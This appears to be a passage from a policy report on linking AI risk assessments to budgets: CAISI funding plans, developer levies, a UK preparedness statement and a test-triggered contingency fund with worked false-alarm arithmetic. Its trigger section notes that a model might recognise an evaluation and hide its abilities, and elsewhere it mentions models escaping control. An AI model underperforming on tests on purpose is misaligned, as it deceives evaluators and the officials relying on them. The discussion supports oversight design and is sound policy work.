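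In March 2021 the commission published its final report, with legislative text and spending figures for Congress to use. It wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. It also proposed new training for government technologists, including a digital service academy, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2021).

The commission kept working after it delivered its report. Its director, Yll Bajraktari, told Defense Daily that commissioners would spend the next six months trying to get specific proposals into that year's defence authorisation bill. The bill was a good choice because Congress passes one every year, even when it passes little else. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress* reports that several of the commission's earlier recommendations were already in the previous bill.

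Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the share of recommendations that Congress adopted. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), relaying an article in Wired, claims that the recommendations had entered "over 190 laws" that year. This can't be right, because Congress enacted only about 80 laws in all of 2021. The number may refer to provisions or to proposals in bills. Even a correct count would give a new reporting duty the same weight as a multibillion-dollar programme.

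The commission had more success getting provisions into law than securing money. Defence authorisations provide no money, and Congress came nowhere near $32 billion a year for non-defence research. The commission's largest apparent funding success was the roughly $52.7 billion that Congress provided for the semiconductor industry in August 2022. The commission had urged Congress to support domestic chip-making, but this was not the main reason for the funding. Congress had authorised the subsidies two months before the commission's final report came out, and a worldwide chip shortage and rivalry with China had made them popular.

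Still, its draft text meant that a legislator who liked a proposal didn't have to find a lawyer to write it or guess what it would cost. Jay Obernolte had no such help when he tried to raise CAISI's budget in 2026.

### Which of these features AI shares

Some of these findings steered money better than others, partly because officials could name something to buy and measure how much of it they had, and because the threat changed little while they bought it.

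| Case | Something to buy | A measurable target | A stable threat | Effect of the assessment on money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project BioShield | Vaccines and drugs | Doses in the stockpile | Mostly | Steered money that Congress had already provided |
| Climate adaptation | Many things, from flood defences to cooler hospitals | Few | It grows over decades | No clear effect |
| Security grants | Equipment and training | Weak | Partly | Divided a fixed total |
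| Countermeasures budget | Vaccines, drugs and storage | A costed need | Partly | Exposed a gap; no clear increase |
| High-Risk List | Usually a reform, not a purchase | Progress on five criteria | Usually | GAO claims large savings |
| Planetary defence | Telescopes | 90% of objects found | Yes | Little at first; a useful argument later |
| AI commission | Research, training and chips | Sums and dates | No | Shaped some laws; missed its largest sums |

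An AI preparedness measure can have all three features or none of them. Offline backups for hospitals have all three. An official can order them, count how many hospitals could work without their network for a week, and expect them to remain useful whichever model an attacker has. They are the closest thing in AI preparedness to a stock of smallpox vaccine and, like the vaccine, would need regular testing and replacement.

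Model testing has two of the three features. CAISI can hire staff and buy computing time, and Congress could measure the share of leading models that it tests before release. But results from last year's hacking tests may be of little use in judging this year's models, so the money would have to pay for a continuing service. A ten-year contract for a fixed product made sense for anthrax, a disease that changes slowly, but would be a bad way to buy model testing.

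Preparedness for a model that escapes control has none of them yet. Nobody can name a product that would reliably contain such a model, or say how much of the danger a given programme would remove. VaxGen's contract shows the risk of paying for such measures as though they were ready. The government had a recognised threat, a reserved fund and a willing company, but it still could not buy the vaccine because the vaccine did not work.

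## Proposals for tying AI assessments to budgets

Several groups want AI assessments to have more effect on spending than any current law gives them. Their plans range from sending reports to two more committees to creating a fund that opens when a model fails a test. Most depend on some version of this argument:

1. The assessments are reliable enough to act on.
2. Money would reduce the risk.
3. Without a formal link to the assessments, the money won't come.
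4. The link won't corrupt the assessments.

If all four claims are true, governments should link the assessments to budgets.

### Testing the argument

Nobody can check whether an estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe is accurate, because no such catastrophe has happened. Tests of existing models can also mislead. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that a model's performance increasingly depends on its "scaffolding", the tools and instructions that testers build around it. Two competent teams could therefore test the same model and report different abilities. But some decisions don't require a precise estimate. An official who sees a model break into a copy of a hospital's network can ask for repairs without knowing the yearly probability of a catastrophe. The assessments are good enough to justify cheap or specific measures, but probably not a very expensive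 programme.

Another objection is that more money might not reduce the risk. Spending on testing buys information, which makes a hospital safer only if a developer or network owner acts on it. Nobody can yet name a product that would work against a model that escapes control. Supporters can reply that developers do use test results, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both credited AISI with finding vulnerabilities in their models. Spending on testing therefore probably reduces the risk, though nobody has measured by how much.

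Britain funded AISI without a formal link between assessments and budgets, and President Trump asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget without one. American law requires a costed plan for vaccines and similar products, yet funding has stayed roughly flat. A formal link is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for funding. Supporters could still argue that without a link, the money depends on finding a minister who happens to care. Jay Obernolte's withdrawn amendment supports this argument, because an official cost estimate would have removed his stated reason for withdrawing it. But the argument justifies only a weaker link, which would require officials to decide by a certain date without requiring them to provide money.

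Linking assessments to money also gives people a reason to pressure the assessor. A White House that wants to spend less would prefer milder findings, and AP found that CAISI's staff already reported to the White House. CAISI might prefer alarming findings if it received the money. Supporters can reply that assessors face political pressure anyway, and that a good design can limit it. One office could test the model, another could estimate the cost of a response, and a third could receive the money. Project BioShield similarly separates the threat finding from the purchase. Separating these roles makes corruption harder, but a president who controls all three offices could still pressure them.

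The proposals depend on different parts of this argument. A rule that officials must estimate the cost of their recommendations could be useful even if the assessments are poor. A fund that releases money automatically needs reliable assessments, measures worth funding and an assessor who can resist pressure.

| Proposal | Where it comes from | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Costed options in the assessment | A clause that Congress dropped in 2022; think-tank papers | About $1.75 million a year for five analysts |
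| Delivery to appropriators, with a duty to respond | Bills require briefings for other committees; other fields supply the duty | Staff time |
| AI preparedness crosscut | Budget tables in other fields | Staff time |
| Stable funding for CAISI | A House bill and several papers | $20 million to $155 million a year, plus any setup costs |
| Fees on developers | Fee clauses for other agencies | Developers pay |
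| Yearly statement to Parliament | A House of Lords committee report | Staff time |
| Contingency fund with a trigger | A paper that proposes the alarm but not the fund | $50 million per release in the example below |

### A price for each finding

An assessor who finds that hospitals can't work without their networks could set out two or three possible responses, with the cost of each and a rough estimate of the harm it would prevent. The Senate's 2022 bill on catastrophic risks would have required a budget proposal for keeping the government running, but Congress left that requirement out of the final law.

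IFP has done this kind of costing for CAISI. It started with the tasks the administration had given the centre, mostly in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and worked out the staff, computing and contracts each would require. A limited CAISI, which could run basic tests for the most serious dangers, would cost $26 million a year, close to the President's request of $27 million. A CAISI that could do all the tasks would cost $84 million.

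| Work in the full version | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overheads, contractors and computing | About $32 million |

IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, the first four lines would pay for about 150 people. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, puts CAISI's current staff at 20 to 30. Thirty people would cost $10.5 million, slightly more than Congress gives the centre. IFP says CAISI has also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

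IFP's $84 million estimate could be too low. It sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $6 million. If the tests needed five times as much computing, the total would be about $107 million. IFP also expects finished tests to last many years without major updates, which seems optimistic given how quickly the models change. Because IFP states these assumptions, legislators can challenge them.

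Sceptics may dismiss an assessment that includes a cost estimate as a bid for money, particularly if the assessor would receive the funds. A separate team could prepare the estimate. Five analysts would cost $1.75 million a year at IFP's rate, and the Congressional Budget Office, which already estimates the cost of bills, could check their work.

### Appropriators, and a duty to reply

New bills still tend to send findings to committees that don't control funding. Two House Democrats reintroduced the CISA Securing AI Task Force Act on 8 October. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*, the task force would brief the homeland security committees twice a year.

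The think tanks' proposals have a similar gap. Mahmood wants CAISI to write a quarterly report, with a classified annex, for the national security adviser, Cabinet secretaries and the leaders of the intelligence and China committees, among others, but he doesn't name the appropriators. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an expanded centre called "CAISI+", whose director could put urgent warnings in the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the National Security Council. Both are good ways to reach people who can order an immediate response, but those people don't set next year's budget. The centre would also report to Congress every year, though the proposal doesn't specify which committees would get the report.

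It would be easy to add both Appropriations Committees to the list of recipients, but harder to make anyone reply. Congress is unlikely to bind itself to answer every report, but it could require the responsible department and the White House budget office to do so. They could have 90 days, for example, to say whether they would fund each recommendation, how much they would request, and why. The Transportation Secretary must already respond within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents.

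The ROOT CAUSE Act, a House Republican bill to create a board that investigates cyber incidents, would be a convenient place for a rule requiring responses to recommendations. The board would recommend ways to prevent similar incidents, but Executive Gov reports that it would have no regulatory or enforcement power. Requiring responses would give the board some influence without giving it those powers.

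The British government must respond to its climate advisers, and it has often agreed with their recommendations without funding them. Requiring every response to state how much money the government will commit, and to explain why if the amount is zero, would make this harder to hide.

### One table for every agency

The White House budget office could order a crosscut of AI preparedness spending across agencies without waiting for Congress. The multi-year budget for vaccines and other medical countermeasures is a reasonable model. The federal government has also published tables of what its agencies spend on AI research.

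Two columns would make it easier to decide what to include. One would list work that exists because of AI, such as CAISI's tests, and the other would list general work that would also help in an AI emergency, such as CISA's support for hospitals. If the columns weren't added together, readers could see a large cut to CISA even when CAISI got a small increase, and they wouldn't mistake billions of dollars of ordinary cybersecurity spending for AI preparedness.

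Agencies would still have a reason to relabel existing work as AI. A manager who learns that AI attracts money could rename a cybersecurity project, and reported AI spending would grow even though the agency bought nothing new. The budget office could keep its definitions fixed for several years and recalculate earlier figures whenever it changed them. The crosscut wouldn't provide money, but appropriators on three subcommittees would at least see the same total.

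### Money for CAISI that lasts

H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law, is the only legislation in the table below. The other plans come from papers. To make the plans comparable, the last column assumes five years at the proposed rate.

| Plan | Yearly budget | Setup cost | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | None stated | $100 million |
| Mahmood | $50–100 million | None stated | $250–500 million |
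| IFP, full version | $84 million | None stated | $420 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million | $155–275 million | $490 million–$1.05 billion |

The Federation of American Scientists asks for the most money, partly because it wants a computing facility that could resist hackers working for a hostile state. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and a badly protected copy would be a tempting target. The facility would need only a few hundred advanced chips, but the security would be expensive. In the meantime, the federation suggests using classified computers at the Energy Department's laboratories. If that works well, Congress could fund more staff now and decide on the facility later.

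The Federation also wants a five-year authorisation, a separate multi-year budget line, and a GAO review in the third year. The review answers the main objection to stable funding, that it protects bad programmes as well as good ones. Congress already knows how to write the budget clause. The November draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would give the International Trade Administration $590 million and let it spend $102 million of that as late as September 2028. A similar clause would let CAISI take its time over hiring without losing unspent money at the end of the year.

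Support for a larger CAISI crosses political lines. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's magazine *City Journal*, also argues that the centre needs more capacity. But supporters disagree about what it should do. Mahmood wants CAISI to help American companies stay ahead, oppose foreign regulation and stay out of diversity programmes. The Federation puts more weight on catastrophic risks and research into controlling AI. Unless Congress sets the centre's duties along with its budget, a later president could redirect the money.

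The bill's prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the bills from Obernolte's wider AI package had reached the House floor. Obernolte said they might be combined for a vote in December. A combined vote could speed up passage, but the package began as a draft that would also override some state AI laws for three years, its most disputed provision. If the bills were combined, that dispute could hold up CAISI's funding.

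IFP lists ways the administration could raise CAISI's funding on its own. The largest source is NIST's research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of which IFP considers flexible. Raising CAISI from $10 million to $84 million would take nearly 10% of that flexible money, while the limited version would take about 2%. However, MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the fiscal 2026 agreement barred agencies from moving money without approval if doing so would cut a programme by more than 5%. The same agreement gave CAISI "up to" $10 million, so even the smaller transfer would go against what appropriators asked for.

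### Making developers pay

American agencies normally have to hand the fees they collect to the Treasury unless Congress lets them keep the money, as the Senate draft does for the trade agency. A similar clause could let AI developers fund CAISI through fees.

An early-warning proposal from the Federation of American Scientists estimated that five to ten companies were developing the most advanced models. If they split IFP's $84 million equally, each would pay between $8.4 million and $16.8 million a year. Companies could avoid a per-test fee by declining tests, so Congress would do better to require every developer above a certain size to pay a flat levy.

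A levy on developers could make CAISI as reluctant to upset them as an auditor they hire. Congress could reduce this danger by setting CAISI's budget and having the Treasury collect the levy, so a company couldn't threaten to take its money elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) addresses the same problem in private testing. It criticizes the continued reliance of AI safety claims on tests by the developers or by firms they choose, and proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluations.

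A bill called the EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and charities could voluntarily support NIST's work, including CAISI's. IFP likes the idea for fellowships and joint projects but thinks CAISI's core work would still need public money. That seems right, since a developer shouldn't be able to donate to the people testing its model.

### A yearly statement to Parliament

MPs can't add money to a budget, so British proposals are meant to make ministers explain themselves. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee wants a yearly statement from the Prime Minister. It also wants the government to publish how Britain performs against seven NATO standards for civil preparedness, which the country signed up to in 2016.

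Britain has tried something similar. The previous Conservative government promised an annual statement, and in September 2023 a minister told peers that the first would come that year, according to Parallel Parliament (2023), a site that republishes parliamentary debates. Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, delivered it in December.

In January, a peer had already warned that the statement could become "formulaic", and suggested a yearly debate in both Houses and a committee to track progress (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023). Another speaker asked about an independent body like the Climate Change Committee. The minister replied that the government had chosen not to set up a new body (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). The idea came up again in a Lords debate in July 2026, when a speaker quoted by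 Westminster Brief wanted an independent body to mark "the Government's homework" on national preparedness.

The UK Government (2026) already publishes a report on how it is carrying out its Resilience Action Plan. The report mentions five new Chief Resilience Officers in a trial with local emergency planners. A Prime Minister could easily fill a speech with such achievements without saying whether the country is any safer.

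A statement would be more useful if it gave the same few figures every year. For AI, these could include the share of leading models that AISI tested before release, the number of hospitals that had worked offline for a day in an exercise, and how long officials took in a drill to identify the developer of an attacking agent. The Prime Minister would have to explain any figure that got worse. The best time for the statement would be before departments send their bids to the Treasury.

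### A fund that opens on an alarm

A contingency fund would hold money that agencies couldn't spend until an assessor reported a particular finding. A 2021 law created a similar fund for cyberattacks, which the Secretary of Homeland Security can open by declaring a "significant incident." Congress provided $100 million for it over five years. An AI attack on hospitals might qualify, but a fund for AI preparedness could open earlier, when testers find a dangerous ability and before anyone uses it.

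The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* comes close to tying assessments to budgets. Written during the Biden administration, it proposed an office costing $8 million a year to receive between 100 and 1,000 reports of dangerous AI abilities and pass them to the right agencies. The system would start small, and Congress and the President could add money once the evidence was stronger. That would require a new decision, however, because the proposal includes no fund tied to the warnings.

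Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a dangerous ability appears in a new model. A test detects it 80% of the time, but gives a false alarm in 20% of the years when no such ability appears. Each alarm releases $50 million.

In 100 such years, the ability would appear in ten, and the test would catch it in eight of those. It would also give a false alarm in 18 of the other 90. Of the 26 alarms, eight, or about 31%, would be right. The government would spend $1.3 billion on the 26 alarms, which would be worthwhile only if the spending prevented more than about $162 million in losses each time an alarm was right.

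| False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right | Loss each correct release must avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | $56 million |
| 5% | 64% | $78 million |
| 10% | 47% | $106 million |
| 20% | 31% | $162 million |
| 40% | 18% | $275 million |
| 80% | 10% | $500 million |

Each extra percentage point of false alarms adds about $5.6 million to the loss that a release must avoid. At a false-alarm rate of 80%, the test is useless because it gives an alarm as often when there is no danger as when there is.

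Reducing false alarms raises the value of each release more than catching more real dangers does. If the test caught every dangerous ability but kept its 20% false alarm rate, the break-even loss would fall only to $140 million. Halving the false alarm rate instead would lower it to $106 million. Catching more dangers is still worth a lot, because the original test misses two of the ten.

The result depends even more on the assumption that a dangerous ability appears in 10% of years, and nobody knows the true share. If it were only 2%, fewer than 8% of alarms would be right, and each correct release would have to avoid about $662 million of loss. If it were 30%, each correct release would have to avoid $79 million.

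A government could also release the money in stages. After a first alarm, it would pay $5 million for a second, equally accurate test, and release the $50 million only if that test also raises an alarm. The break-even loss falls to about $98 million, but the government acts on only 6.4 of the ten real dangers instead of eight. Releasing everything at the first alarm is the better choice only if a release would avoid more than about $419 million of loss. These figures assume that the second test takes no time and makes different mistakes from the first, so a real government would have reason to release the money somewhat sooner.

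### What could go wrong with a trigger

A trigger gives people a reason to keep test results on one side of the threshold. A developer that wants to avoid attention could train its model to do badly on the known test, or the model might recognise the test and hide its ability. If this cut the detection rate in the example from 80% to 40%, the break-even loss would rise from $162 million to $275 million, and the government would miss six of the ten dangers. Testers can keep some tests secret and vary the scaffolding, but they are unlikely to prevent deliberate underperformance completely.

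An administration that didn't want to pay could also raise the assessment score required to release the money. Models and defences both change, so fixing the threshold permanently isn't a good solution. It would be better to let officials change it only in advance and in public, and to make them report for a year what funding the old threshold would have released.

Assessors may also soften a finding when they know it will cost $50 million. They might write that a model "may help" attackers instead of "helps" them, and nobody outside would notice. Congress could have the testers publish a score and specify in law what follows from it. A second tester, such as AISI, could run the same test to make a softened result easier to spot.

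Legislators may dislike the idea because it takes a spending decision away from them. When Congress agreed on its fiscal 2026 budget, Senator Patty Murray said the bills would help ensure that Congress "decides how taxpayer dollars are spent". Congress could keep some control by limiting the size of the fund, making it expire after a few years and giving itself 15 days to block each release. It would also have to decide whether the money goes out if it does nothing in those 15 days. Releasing the money would mean legislators give up some of their power, but holding it back would mostly recreate the present system.

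The last problem is that agencies may spend a fixed fund on the wrong thing. An alarm about hacking calls for repairs to networks, while an alarm about biological weapons might call for better checks on orders of dangerous genetic material. The law could list what agencies may spend the money on after each kind of alarm, and require them to return whatever they don't spend within a year.

The fund would suit things that agencies can buy quickly and need mainly when the danger is real, such as extra incident responders. Hospital backups shouldn't be on the list, because they take months to install and are worth buying without an alarm. The Federation's early-warning paper gives another example. After learning that a new model can find flaws in critical computer systems, CISA could sign a priority contract with the model's developer and use the model to find those flaws first, so that the owners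 can fix them.
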